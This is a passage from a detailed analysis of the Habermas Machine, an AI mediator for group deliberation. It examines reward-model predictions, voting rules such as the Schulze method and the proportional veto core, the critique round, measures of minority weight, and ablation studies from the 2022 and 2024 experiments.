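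How well people's answers predict their preferences also depends on the kind of question they are asked. In the data that Chen and colleagues analyzed, participants had said beforehand how important they found seven qualities in a chatbot's responses, such as factuality, creativity and safety. These priorities had almost no relation to how strongly their ratings favored the text features meant to capture the same qualities. People who valued a quality did tend to prefer chatbots that other participants considered strong on it. But adding the priorities to a model that predicted which response a person would rate higher did not make it detectably more accurate.

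More specific feedback was more informative. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length in later ratings. But even the most useful kinds of personal information raised the share of pairs ordered correctly by only 0.13 percentage points, from the general model's 65.8%. Improving the general model without any personal information raised it by 1.11 points. Demographic details made predictions worse.

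A participant's opinion on the question predicts their vote much better than a general wish for factual answers does, so these figures probably understate how much personal information can improve the Habermas Machine's predictions. But they do suggest that a questionnaire about political values would add little. In the compulsory-voting session, for example, asking "Would you accept compulsory voting if there were no fine?" would probably be more useful than asking how much someone values individual freedom.

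Tessler and colleagues also propose remedies that do not involve questioning participants during the ranking step. Researchers could gather training data from people with a wider range of backgrounds and communication styles, and an AI coach could help participants express their views before the session. The system could also keep several possible rankings for each person, with a probability for each, instead of a single best guess. This would keep an uncertain prediction from counting as a firm vote, but it would not reveal what the person really wanted.

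As built, the reward model fails all three tests of support for reflection. It gives participants no new reasons or information, since they never see its scores. It affects which text they read but does not itself change their judgment. Its success is measured by how well it predicts their rankings, which are another form of endorsement. Asking people to check predictions or answer questions might prompt some reflection, but the model would still aim to predict rankings made within the session, often minutes after people first consider the question. To predict reflective endorsement, meaning what people would endorse after further thought, researchers would need different training data. Participants would write an opinion and rank some statements, spend time with relevant evidence and the best objections to their view, and rank the same statements again days later. The model would learn to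 predict the later ranking from the original opinion. A comparison group would re-rank the statements after the same delay without the extra material, to show how much rankings change anyway. Even if the model predicted these later rankings well, it would only estimate where reflection might lead, and participants in a new session would not have done the reflecting.

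## How predicted rankings become one winning statement

The reward model produces a table of five people's predicted preferences, which the system must then combine into one choice. No rule for doing this is neutral, because choosing a rule means deciding whether a draft that four people love and one hates is better than a draft that all five can live with.

### Combining scores in the prototype

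The 2022 prototype worked directly with the reward model's scores. It put each draft's predicted scores into a social welfare function, a formula from economics that turns individual well-being into one number for a group, and selected the draft with the highest result. Bakker and colleagues used a family of these functions with one adjustable parameter, α (alpha), which controls how heavily the formula penalizes inequality:

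W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the predicted scores of the n people in the group. When α is 0, W is the ordinary average, which gives the utilitarian choice. As α rises, low scores lower W more, and at infinity W equals the lowest score in the group. This is the Rawlsian case, named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for making the worst-off person as well off as possible. At α = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so W is instead the nth root of the product of the scores (the Bernoulli-Nash function).

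Suppose the model predicts scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1 for draft X, and 4 from everyone for draft Y. X wins by 5 to 4 under the utilitarian function, but only by 4.2 to 4 under the Bernoulli-Nash function. With α = 2, X's score falls to 3 and Y wins. At the Rawlsian end, Y wins by 4 to 1.

In practice, the choice of function made no reliable difference. Bakker and colleagues had the prototype select drafts under the utilitarian, Bernoulli-Nash and Rawlsian functions, then calculated W from participants' actual agreement ratings. None of the functions selected the drafts that did best by its own standard. The only difference too large to put down to chance was the opposite of what was expected, since the least satisfied person in a group was better off with the utilitarian function's drafts than with the Rawlsian function's.

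Bakker and colleagues think this happened partly because the utilitarian drafts already raised the lowest ratings, so the three functions were mostly rewarding the same thing. The reward model's training may be another reason. The model learned from comparisons between statements rated by the same person, so nothing ensured that a score of 3 meant the same for two people. If one person's scores are all a point too high, every draft's average rises by the same amount and the utilitarian choice stays the same. But the error can change who appears to be worst off, and so change the Rawlsian choice, which depends only on that person's score.

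### From scores to rankings

The 2024 system dropped the scores and kept only the ranking of the drafts. In their later paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues argued that social welfare functions rely on a "questionable assumption" that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. They also thought scores might reward participants who exaggerate how much they like or dislike an option. Rankings limit the effect of exaggeration because a participant can do no more against a draft than rank it last.

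The disadvantage is that strength of feeling no longer counts. In the example above, a majority vote picks X whether the fifth person finds it slightly annoying or completely unacceptable.

According to *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the supplementary materials, the designers chose the Schulze method partly because it is robust to strategic voting. That robustness matters most when the participants themselves vote. Nobody casts a ballot in the simulated election, so a participant could manipulate it only by writing a misleading opinion. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes people are sincere, and that some might learn to game it with repeated use.

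### How the Schulze method works

Markus Schulze proposed the method in 1997. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists more than 200 organizations that use it, including the Debian software project and several Pirate Parties. Together, these organizations have over four million members.

The method compares candidates two at a time. If one candidate beats each of the others head to head, that candidate wins. The difficulty is that majorities can go in a circle, as in this election with seven voters:

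- Three voters rank A first, B second and C third.
- Two voters rank B first, C second and A third.
- Two voters rank C first, A second and B third.

Statement A beats B by 5 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 2, but C beats A by 4 to 3, so whichever statement wins, a majority would have preferred another one.

Schulze resolves this by counting indirect victories as well as direct ones. A path is a chain of head-to-head comparisons from one candidate to another, such as B over C followed by C over A. A path is only as strong as its weakest link. The path from B to A through C has links of 5 and 4 votes, so its strength is 4, which is better than the 2 votes B gets against A directly. The strongest paths are:

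| From | To | Strongest path | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | A over B | 5 |
| B | A | B over C, C over A | 4 |
| A | C | A over B, B over C | 5 |
| C | A | C over A | 4 |
| B | C | B over C | 5 |
| C | B | C over A, A over B | 4 |

One candidate defeats another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. A defeats both B and C by 5 to 4, so A wins. The four voters who preferred C to A have a reasonable complaint, but if B or C had won, five voters would have had the same complaint. Schulze proves that these path comparisons cannot themselves form a circle, so there is always at least one winner, although ties are possible.

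The Habermas Machine runs this procedure on each batch of 16 drafts, comparing all 120 pairs, and again when the participants rank the four winners. Everyone's ranking has equal weight in both kinds of election.

### Drafts that are nearly the same

Tessler and colleagues wanted a rule with independence of clones, a property that keeps very similar candidates from splitting the vote. The economist Nicolaus Tideman raised the problem in 1987, objecting that an older voting method let people influence an election by nominating many similar candidates. The Habermas Machine can have this problem even if no one intends it, because the same model writes all 16 drafts from the same opinions.

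Three members of a group might oppose fines for not voting while two support them, and the model might write three almost identical drafts against fines and one in favor. If only first choices counted, the three opponents might each pick a different draft, and the draft in favor would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, each draft against fines beats the one in favor by 3 to 2, so one of the three wins.

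The guarantee covers only candidates that every voter ranks next to each other. The reward model can give slightly different scores to two drafts with nearly the same wording, and a third draft may fall between them in someone's predicted ranking. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, by Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, calls the property "brittle" for this reason and cites an election in which near-clones changed the Schulze winner. The method probably still handles similar drafts much better than counting first choices would, but it offers no guarantee for most of the near-duplicates that a language model writes.

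### The objection that Schulze favors majorities

Chooi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the Schulze method is the wrong kind of rule for finding common ground. It will override a minority to satisfy even a slight majority, however much the minority dislikes the result. The two elections make this worse. If three of the five participants have the same tastes, their favorite wins every simulated election, and the other two can only choose among four of the majority's favorites.

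They propose a different standard, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. It gives every group of voters a right to block some outcomes, in proportion to the group's size. A group can block a statement if all its members prefer a large enough set of alternatives to it. The set is large enough if the group's share of the voters plus the set's share of all the alternatives is more than 100%. The proportional veto core consists of the statements that no group can block.

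Take five people, three of whom rank A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, so the Schulze method picks A, which two of the five people like least. The veto core gives a different answer:

- The two voters who rank A last are 40% of the group, and they prefer 67% of the alternatives (B and C) to it. The total is 107%, so they can block A.
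- The three voters who prefer A to B are 60% of the group, but A is only 33% of the alternatives. The total is 93%, so they can't block B.
- All five voters prefer B to C, for a total of 133%, so they can block C.

Only B is in the core. Two people rank it first and the other three rank it second, which is close to what most people mean by common ground.

But this result depends on C, a statement that nobody wants to win. Without C, the two voters couldn't block A, because 40% plus 50% isn't enough. The other three could block B with 60% plus 50%, leaving A as the only statement in the core. B and C are clones, since all five people rank them next to each other, so adding a clone has changed the outcome from A to B. The Schulze method picks A either way. A rule that satisfies the veto core therefore has to give up independence of clones, at least in cases like this one.

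Chooi and colleagues think that giving up independence of clones can be an advantage. They imagine a language model that writes 100 drafts, of which 99 are neutral summaries that voters see as interchangeable and one insults a minority. A voting rule with independence of clones treats the 99 neutral drafts as one option, so the insult wins if a slight majority prefers it. Under the veto core, any voters who make up more than 1% of the total could block the insult because they prefer the other 99% of the drafts, so one person in a group of five would be enough.

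The example also shows a weakness in the proposal, which treats a statement's frequency as a sign of its legitimacy. This works well for blocking insults, but the majority can just as easily block a compromise that a minority hopes for if the drafting model rarely writes it. This could happen often, because language models tend to reproduce common arguments and miss rare ones. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest, among other options, generating each draft from the perspective of a randomly chosen voter.

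#### What a veto would look like in practice

The veto core would be easy to add to the simulated election. In Moulin's procedure, voters take turns eliminating the remaining alternative they like least. With 16 drafts and five people, each person eliminates three, and the one left is always in the core. The system could do this with the predicted rankings it already has, but if it predicts someone's preferences badly, it might veto the wrong drafts on that person's behalf.

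A veto would have much less effect in the participants' own vote, which has only four statements. One person is 20% of the group and can prefer at most three of the four statements, or 75%, to the one they like least. These add up to 95%, so one person could not block any statement. Two people could block only a statement that both ranked last.

### Experiments with simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues compared voting rules on six American political topics. For each election, they picked 100 simulated voters from a collection of fictional adults modeled on US census data. A language model, GPT-5 mini, wrote one statement from each voter's perspective, then ranked all 100 statements as each voter would. The voting rules had access to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, chosen at random. The researchers ran 40 elections per topic and checked each winner against the preferences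 of all 100 voters.

They measured how far each winner fell outside the veto core with a number called the critical epsilon. It is the amount by which the strongest blocking group's total exceeds 100%, expressed as a fraction, so lower is better and 0 means that the statement is in the core. In the five-person example, A has a critical epsilon of 0.067. These are the averages for the three most polarizing topics:

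| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze method | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 |
| Plurality (first choices only) | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |

In veto by consumption, all voters eliminate their least favorite statements at the same rate. The Borda count gives a statement one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. The order of the five voting rules was the same on the other three topics and on a collection of real-world preference data.

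Veto by consumption was bound to do well, because it always picks from the veto core of the voters and statements it has. The more useful result is that the Schulze method came close. Even on abortion, its winners missed the standard by an average of 0.0108, or about one voter in a hundred. It also did better than a random choice on every topic, whereas counting first choices did so on none. These results suggest that the Schulze method usually finds something close to common ground, although an average can hide individual elections in which a minority did badly.

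Each statement in the experiment expressed one person's view, whereas the Habermas Machine's drafts are all meant to combine the group's views, so the choice of rule may matter even less for the machine. That would fit the prototype's null result. But real people may have stronger and stranger dislikes than a language model gives to fictional people, which could make the choice matter more.

Chooi and colleagues suggest the Borda count as a practical compromise, because it is simple and came second in every test. But clones can change its results too. In the five-person example, B beats A by 7 points to 6 under the Borda count, but if C drops out, A beats B by 3 to 2.

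They also tested skipping the vote and asking a GPT model to write a common-ground statement itself. The model did fairly well with a varied population, but much worse on some topics when all the voters were conservatives. Given 20 of these voters' statements on abortion, it wrote statements with an average critical epsilon of 0.23, worse than the 0.18 for a statement picked at random. Veto by consumption stayed at 0.0013. The researchers had expected the model to do worse with this group, since developers train such models to suit the general population. This is a good argument for keeping some kind of election in the system, because a group with unusual views can't rely on the model alone to produce a compromise it would find reasonable.

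#### Are 16 drafts enough?

A related result helps answer whether 16 drafts are enough. The researchers allow for a margin, ε, by which a group's total must exceed 100% before the group can block a statement. They prove that a randomly generated draft has at least an ε chance of being one that no group can block. For 16 drafts to include such a draft with 95% certainty, ε has to be about 0.17. At that margin, a lone dissenter in a group of five could block a statement only if they preferred more than 97% of all possible statements to it. About 59 drafts would reduce the margin to 0.05.

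Finding the right draft is harder than generating it. In the worst case, the number of drafts needed to identify one grows with 1/ε², so halving the margin ε takes about four times as many. In the experiments, 20 statements were usually plenty, but the worst-case results suggest that 16 drafts can't guarantee much to a very small minority, whatever the voting rule.

### Average influence and guaranteed influence

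Tessler and colleagues found that winning statements on average gave minority opinions at least as much weight as the minority's share of the group. Chooi and colleagues don't dispute this, but they point out that an average doesn't guarantee it for any particular group. A majoritarian rule can produce balanced statements most of the time because the generative model can work a minority's concerns into its drafts before any vote, and a majority may be happy to endorse a draft that makes concessions. But in a group of five, the same rule can produce a statement that leaves out two people's views if the other three prefer one without concessions.

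Good average results are probably enough for an experiment or a discussion with nothing at stake, but if the statement will influence a real decision, people who expect to be in the minority have reason to want a guarantee. The voting rule is the easiest part of the system to replace because changing it requires no new training. Tessler and colleagues call it a "transparent lever" and say that designers could adjust it to amplify minority voices. DeepMind has published data from its experiments, so researchers could recount the participants' real votes under other rules and see how often the winner changes.

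A veto lets a minority avoid what it most dislikes, but the system would have to produce several statements to give the minority one of its own. In *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, Revel and Pénigaud (2025) identify *Generative Social Choice* as the only method they reviewed that provably guarantees representation. When that method produces five statements for 1,000 people, the guarantee covers any view shared by at least 200 of them, but when it produces only one, the guarantee covers only a view that all 1,000 share.

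### From five people to a thousand

Most public decisions affect far more than five people, so Tessler and colleagues suggest merging statements in stages, which they call hierarchical aggregation. They imagine 1,000 residents discussing a local issue at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system would produce a group statement for each table, combine the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combine the ten clusters' statements into one. That makes 111 mediations, each small enough for a person to check.

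Language models can now read 1,000 opinions at once, so the main reason for the stages is oversight. Tessler and colleagues worry that simply maximizing endorsement in a very large group may produce "short, bland statements that say little of substance." A statement that everyone can accept gets harder to write as the group grows, and the easiest solution is to leave out anything someone might object to. It would also be hard to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions included some that the model had made up. With stages, residents could follow what happened to their own table's statement at each level. Tessler and colleagues also suggest having other AI models critique the statements to help people notice flaws.

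Nobody has tested the full scheme, and it could underrepresent minority views. Suppose 30% of the residents hold a certain view and the organizers assign people to tables at random. The view would have a majority at only about five of the 100 tables. If each table's statement mainly reflected its majority, the view of these 300 people would appear in few of the statements entering the second stage and would probably disappear in the third. The mediator could prevent this by recording disagreements in each table's statement, but statements that list every disagreement soon become long, and rewarding broad endorsement does little to keep the disagreements in.

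Sampling might avoid some of these problems. Chooi and colleagues prove that the number of drafts and individual judgments needed to find a statement close to the veto core does not depend on the size of the population. A system could generate drafts, have randomly chosen residents take turns eliminating the one they like least, and stop when one is left. The judgments would come from real people instead of a reward model, but most residents would have no part in the selection. The organizers could let everyone vote on a few finalists, which would also be a sensible last step for the tables.

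A voting rule can change whose views count, but it gives participants no new reasons or information that would change those views. It does help determine which drafts they read, so it can bring a new idea like the turnout proposal to the group or discard it. Ranking four statements may make people think, whichever rule is used to count the rankings. The critical epsilon does measure something other than endorsement, but it also takes people's preferences as given and measures only how the rule treats them. A better voting rule would help meet what Revel and Pénigaud call the mirror criterion, which requires that people recognize themselves in a collective judgment. They distinguish this from a reflective criterion, which requires that people examine what they want in light of competing values.

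## What the critique round changes

Voting lets participants reject a bad statement but not repair it. In the critique round, they explain in their own words what is wrong with the winning statement, and the system writes new versions.

### From critiques to revised statements

Each participant reads the winning initial statement and privately writes a short paragraph about it, called a critique. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues described critiques as comments that may express approval or disapproval or suggest improvements. The generative model then writes new drafts from the original opinions, the winning statement and all the critiques, and the system selects among them as it did among the initial statements.

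The generative model can use a participant's critique to change the text, and the reward model uses it to predict how that participant would rank the new drafts. The second use may matter a good deal, because a short opening opinion may not show what the participant thinks of a later compromise, such as spending public money on turnout. Once a group statement includes that spending, the participant can respond to it directly in a critique.

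The system does not have to adopt a critique. A draft that gives one person what they asked for must still win a simulated election in which everyone's predicted ranking counts equally. If the other four members already like the statement, a draft that barely changes it may well win.

Participants never see one another's critiques, only the revised statements, with no explanation of what changed or why. Suppose one person objects that fines for not voting would hurt poor people most, and the revised statements don't address this. The other four may never learn that anyone raised the point. The critic can't tell whether the generative model left the point out of every draft or addressed it in drafts that lost the simulated election.

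Nobody critiques the final statement either, so new mistakes can survive. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) reused data from the virtual citizens' assembly and had to cut stray text from 29 group statements. One statement about prison numbers ended with supposed comments from participants, including "The group worked really well together." The participants had never met, so the generative model had probably kept writing past the end of the statement and made up the feedback. Participants can point out an error like this in an initial statement, but if it appears in a revised one, they can only rank that statement low or choose the initial winner instead.

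More rounds would give people more chances to object, but the experiments stopped after one, so there is no evidence on whether a second would help as much as the first. More rounds would also take more of participants' time. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, argues that AI mediation speeds up the mediator's work without reducing the reading and writing participants must do, and treats this as the main limit on such systems.

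### Do people prefer the revised statements?

Tessler and colleagues asked participants in three main cohorts (1,692 people in 349 groups) to make a final choice between the initial winning statement and the revised one. Participants chose the revised statement 68% of the time in the first cohort (95% confidence interval 66 to 71%), 64% in the second (62 to 66%) and 66% in the third (64 to 69%). The preference remained after the researchers controlled for statement length, and the citizens' assembly also preferred the revised statements.

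This is a bigger margin than in the comparison with human mediators, where participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. That comparison had no critique round, so it tested only initial statements. The full procedure might have beaten the mediators by more, but the mediators could presumably also have improved their statements given critiques.

However, factors other than quality could have influenced participants' choice between the initial and revised statements. People tend to value something more after working for it, which psychologists call effort justification, and participants had put extra work into the revised statement. They also read it later. They had just spent several minutes looking for faults in the initial winner, which could have lowered their opinion of it regardless of the revision's quality.

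Tessler and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment with 245 people in 50 groups. Everyone wrote critiques as usual, then rated and ranked a new set of statements, some from a version of the system that had received the critiques and some from a version that had not. Because participants had done the same work before seeing either kind of statement, their effort could not favor one kind over the other. They still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher, and the result held after the researchers controlled for length.

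The size of the effect is harder to judge. The *Science* article gives a regression coefficient of 0.34 (standard error 0.12). If this is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for models of choices between two options, it implies that people preferred the statement with critiques about 58% of the time (95% confidence interval roughly 53 to 64%). Some of the two-thirds preference in the main cohorts may therefore come from effort and order. But this experiment was much smaller and used rankings instead of a final choice, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

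The article is also unclear about what the comparison statements lacked. Its text describes them as the output of a system that did not receive the critiques, while a figure caption calls them initial statements. A normal revision uses both the critiques and the initial winner, which the group has already voted for. If the comparison system had neither, part of the benefit could come from building on a statement the group was known to like.

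The experiment also can't separate the effects of the two uses of a critique. Participants may have preferred the new statements because the generative model used the critiques to write better drafts, or because the reward model used the extra text from each person to pick better among drafts of similar quality. Researchers could test this by giving the critiques to only one model at a time.

People may also like a statement more when they recognize their own point in it. In 2026, Tessler and colleagues reported that participants felt they had affected the final outcome most of the time. Feeling this influence could be a good reason to endorse a statement, even if the statement is no better reasoned and the participant hasn't reconsidered the issue.

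#### Do revisions win by being vague?

A revision could also gain support by becoming vaguer, so that people with different views can each read it their own way. Dong and colleagues expected this effect and tested for it in 612 initial and revised winning statements from the citizens' assembly.

The ambiguity score measures how much readers disagree about what a statement implies in particular cases. For a statement about reducing the prison population, one case was a proposed presumption against prison sentences of under 12 months. A language model played 30 people and judged whether each of 60 such proposals fit the statement. If p is the average judgment that a proposal fits, the score for that proposal is 4p(1 − p). An even split gives the maximum score of 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.36, and full agreement gives 0. The statement's score is the average over all the proposals.

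In groups that started out divided, participants were less likely to strongly agree with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to feel neutral or agree slightly. The share who disagreed changed little. Vagueness therefore seems to have weakened support without winning over opponents, so it probably doesn't explain why the revised statements succeeded.

This evidence is indirect because Dong and colleagues pooled initial and revised statements, so it does not show whether critiques made the statements clearer or vaguer. The simulated readers are also an imperfect substitute for people. In a separate test on 20 university speech policies, their ambiguity scores correlated at 0.48 with those of human readers. Some of the simulated readers were also poorly suited to a British assembly, such as a Michigan homeowner who wanted savings from prisons to lower her property taxes.

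### How much weight the minority gets

Tessler and colleagues also studied whose views the revised statements reflect. They used text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their model, Sentence-T5, uses 768 numbers per text. The analysis had four steps:

1. For each question, the researchers embedded one short text on each side, such as one in favor of raising taxes and one against. The line between these two points is the position axis.
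2. They projected every opinion and group statement onto this line, which means finding the point on the line closest to each text. This gives each text a score for how far it leans toward one side. The analysis sets aside everything else in the embedding.
3. They divided each group into a majority and a minority, according to which side of neutral people had chosen when they rated the position statement before deliberation.
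4. They used regression to find the mix of opinion scores that best reproduced the score of the group statement. The weights in the mix add up to 1, and the minority's share of them is its total weight.

If everyone on the same side had the same score, the last step would come down to this equation, where w is the minority's weight:

statement score = (1 − w) × majority score + w × minority score

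The researchers estimated the weight separately for each way a group could split, such as four against one or three against two, and then averaged the results.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, matching their share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements, with a standard error of 0.03. The 95% confidence interval for the revised weight is about 0.30 to 0.42, so minorities probably did get more than their share, but perhaps only slightly more.

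Raising the minority's weight from 0.29 to 0.36 changes the statement only slightly. If 0 means "disagree" and 1 means "agree," and the majority's opinions score 0.8 and the minority's 0.2, the revision would move the statement from about 0.63 to about 0.58, or 7% of the distance between the two sides.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and that the revision moves toward the critics. This is plausible, since the people least happy with a statement usually have the most to say. But the minority's weight could also rise for some other reason, such as the model tending to write more balanced text on a second attempt. The researchers could check by calculating the minority's weight in the statements from the experiment that withheld the critiques. If it is about 0.29 there, the critiques probably caused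 the increase.

The extra weight does not seem to have come at the majority's expense. If minorities are 29% of participants and the revised statement wins 66% of all choices in the final comparison, then about 52% of majority members must have chosen it, even if every minority member did too. This estimate is rough because the final choice has the problems of effort and order described above, and some groups had no minority. Still, it supports the researchers' view that the system was finding common ground and not just switching from favoring one side to favoring the other.

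#### What one axis leaves out

Participants' scores on the position axis correlated at 0.64 with their own ratings of the position statement, so the axis accounts for about 41% of the variation in those ratings. That is good enough for comparing averages over hundreds of rounds, but a single statement's score could be quite misleading.

The average may also hide differences between groups. A lone dissenter is in a very different situation from a pair of dissenters, and groups with a pair could account for most of the increase. Like the voting rule, a good average doesn't guarantee anything for any particular minority.

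A more serious limitation is that the regression uses the participants' original opinions, not their critiques. It shows that revised statements moved toward the minority's side of the question, but not that they addressed the minority's critiques of the initial statement. The *Science* article's summary goes further, saying that the system "demonstrably incorporated minority critiques into revised statements." Others have repeated a version of this claim, including *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), which reports that the system incorporated dissenting voices.

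A critic might object that fines would hurt poor people most. One revision might add, "Some of us worry about the effect on people with low incomes, but we believe fines are justified." Another might propose fines that rise with income. Only the second answers the objection, but both could move the same distance along the axis. A third could move just as far by softening "we believe" to "we tend to believe," without mentioning the critique.

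The axis may also miss the best revisions. The turnout proposal in the compulsory-voting session was useful because it moved beyond the argument over fines, and a scale from "disagree" to "agree" can't capture that. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues called the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas and framings that go beyond a combination of the initial opinions.

A more direct test would have people read each critique next to the revised statement and judge whether the statement ignores, mentions or answers the critic's point. Researchers could also ask the critics themselves to judge this, much as *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* asked people how well a summary represented their view. Tessler and colleagues had outside judges rate whether statements included the minority view, and found no detectable difference between the system and human mediators.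 But those statements came from the experiment without a critique round, so the ratings cannot show what critiques add.

### What writing a critique does for the critic

All of these results are about the statements. To write a critique, a person has to read a paragraph, usually one that includes views other than their own, closely enough to find something wrong with it. They may discover that they can't say why they dislike a sentence, or that an argument they expected to reject is fairly good. But they may also repeat their original opinion.

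*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* gives some reason to doubt that the critique round improves reflection. In its experiment, some participants spent seven minutes writing about their view of a policy, what they did and didn't know about it, and how an opponent might reason. Others watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy in groups of three, and a language model scored the discussions on qualities such as how well people justified their claims and whether they respected counterarguments. The 132 writing groups did not have detectably better discussions than the 131 video groups. The writers became less confident that they understood the policy, but their positions also became slightly more extreme. Critiquing a statement might work better because it gives people someone else's text to respond to, but they are still writing alone, so it might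 have the same problem.

On the three tests, the critique round has the best case for reflection of any part of the system so far. It can give participants new reasons, since a revised statement may include another person's objection, although they never see the critique itself. It clearly changes the text, and it could also change the critic's judgment, because writing a critique makes a person examine the text. But the experiment that withheld critiques from the system can't show whether this happens, because all 245 participants wrote them. It uses rankings, which are a form of endorsement, to measure how critiques affect the statement. The minority's weight is a different kind of measure, but it also describes the text. The missing comparison is between groups that write critiques and groups that spend the same time on an unrelated task. Both would read the same initial and revised statements,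 so only the writing would differ. Afterwards, all participants would explain their own position and respond to the best objection to it, and judges who did not know which groups had written critiques would score the quality of their reasons.

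## Which parts account for the endorsement

Participants endorsed the machine's statements fairly strongly even before the critique round, so the drafting model and the simulated election must account for much of its success. The researchers tried to separate their effects with ablations, which remove part of a system to see how much worse it does.

### The 2024 ablation

Tessler and colleagues compared the four versions of the system that supplied the statements in the compulsory-voting session. Each version used either the fine-tuned model or the original Chinchilla to write drafts, and showed participants either the winner of a simulated election or a random draft.

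Each group rated and ranked statements from the different versions side by side. This makes the comparison fair, because an easy question or a generous group raises the ratings of every version alike. The data came from the three main cohorts, in which 1,692 people in 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds.

The main text of the *Science* article gives no effect sizes for this comparison, but Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the simulated election was "most responsible" for the statements that groups endorsed highly.

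Skipping the simulated election removes both the reward model and the voting rule, so the ablation can't show which matters more. The reward model probably does, because three different ways of combining the predicted scores did about equally well in the prototype. This suggests that the exact method of combining them matters less than the quality of the predictions.

A simulation in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* also suggests that how well an election works depends on how accurate its predictions are. The re-created Habermas Machine, which had no specially trained reward model, did not improve when it had more drafts to choose from, but a simpler method that picked the best available draft did. The simpler method's advantage was partly built in, because it chose drafts using the same kind of language-model probabilities that the researchers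 used to score the results. Still, its improvement shows that the larger sets contained better drafts, which the simulated election failed to find.

### The 2022 ablation

The experiments on the prototype do come with numbers, and at first sight they point the other way. Bakker and colleagues compared four versions, each adding one step to the version before:

1. The original Chinchilla with a prompt describing a citizens' jury.
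2. The same model with three worked examples in the prompt.
3. The fine-tuned model, writing a single draft.
4. The fine-tuned model writing 16 drafts, with the reward model's scores selecting one.

Every version wrote two statements on each question, and participants rated all eight. On familiar topics, 530 people took part in groups of five. On topics held out of training, 267 people took part in groups of four. The table gives the gain in agreement from each added step, with standard errors in brackets:

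| Step added | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0.05 (0.06) | 0.17 (0.09) |
| Fine-tuning | 0.40 (0.06) | 0.35 (0.07) |
| Selection | 0.12 (0.05) | 0.26 (0.07) |

These are regression coefficients on a log-odds scale. If half of the ratings for one version are "agree" or "strongly agree," a coefficient of 0.12 means that 53% of the next version's ratings would be that high, and a coefficient of 0.40 means that 60% would.

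By this measure, fine-tuning helped more than three times as much as selection did on familiar topics. On new topics their effects were much closer, and the difference between 0.35 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance. The worked examples made no detectable difference, even though the researchers had drawn them from the prototype's better earlier statements.

The picture changes when the measure is unanimity. Bakker and colleagues took the questions that had initially divided a group and counted how often a version produced a statement with which every member at least somewhat agreed. They also counted how many of each version's statements divided the group less than the original position statement did:

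| Version | Unanimous support | Less divisive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 33.8% | 54.6% |
| Prompt with examples | 31.6% | 53.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 31.9% | 58.8% |
| Fine-tuned with selection | 40.8% | 65.6% |

Fine-tuning had no effect on unanimity, while selection raised it by about nine percentage points. This makes sense, since the researchers chose the fine-tuning examples for quality, and only selection was based on how likely the particular people in the group were to agree.

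### Do the two studies agree?

Both studies found that selection helps. They seem to disagree about whether it helps more than fine-tuning, but the answer in the 2022 study depended on the measure, and selection might have looked more important in the 2024 study for several reasons.

One difference is that the 2024 study tested selection on the original model's drafts, while the 2022 study added it only after fine-tuning. Selection may have helped more on the original model's drafts because it depends on the drafts differing. If a group's approval of different drafts follows a bell curve, the best of 16 will on average be about 1.8 standard deviations better than a typical draft. A reward model whose predictions correlate at 0.5 with the group's real approval would capture half of that, or 0.9 standard deviations. Fine-tuning makes drafts better on average but probably also more alike, and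 halving the spread would halve what selection can add.

The reward model had also changed. The prototype's was trained on 10,434 pairs of ratings that differed by at least two points. The Habermas Machine's was much smaller and was trained on direct rankings collected in a larger training effort, so if it predicted better, the data must have more than compensated for the smaller model.

Fine-tuning and selection are also less separate than the ablations suggest. The second round of fine-tuning used drafts that a reward model had already selected, so some of the benefit that appears to come from fine-tuning in an ablation comes from selection.

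This makes the designers' summary believable, especially if "endorsed highly" means winning over a whole group and not just raising its average rating. It doesn't show how large the difference was in 2024.

Selection probably matters even more relative to fine-tuning now than it did then. The original Chinchilla only continued text, so fine-tuning partly served to teach it the task. Companies now train their models extensively to follow instructions, and Tessler and colleagues noted in 2026 that someone could build a Habermas Machine from ordinary prompted chatbots. Fine-tuning would likely add less to a model that already writes competent group statements. Selection could still add a good deal if the drafts varied enough, but modern models tend to repeat the same common arguments, which would limit the gain.

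In 2022, model size had an effect, but a smaller one than training. Bakker and colleagues built a version of the complete prototype from models with 1.4 billion parameters and tested it with 224 people. It beat the 70-billion-parameter model prompted with worked examples about 75% of the time, and lost to the full-size prototype 59% of the time. However, the small version learned from statements the large model had written, which gave it an advantage.

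#### A better fit or better writing?

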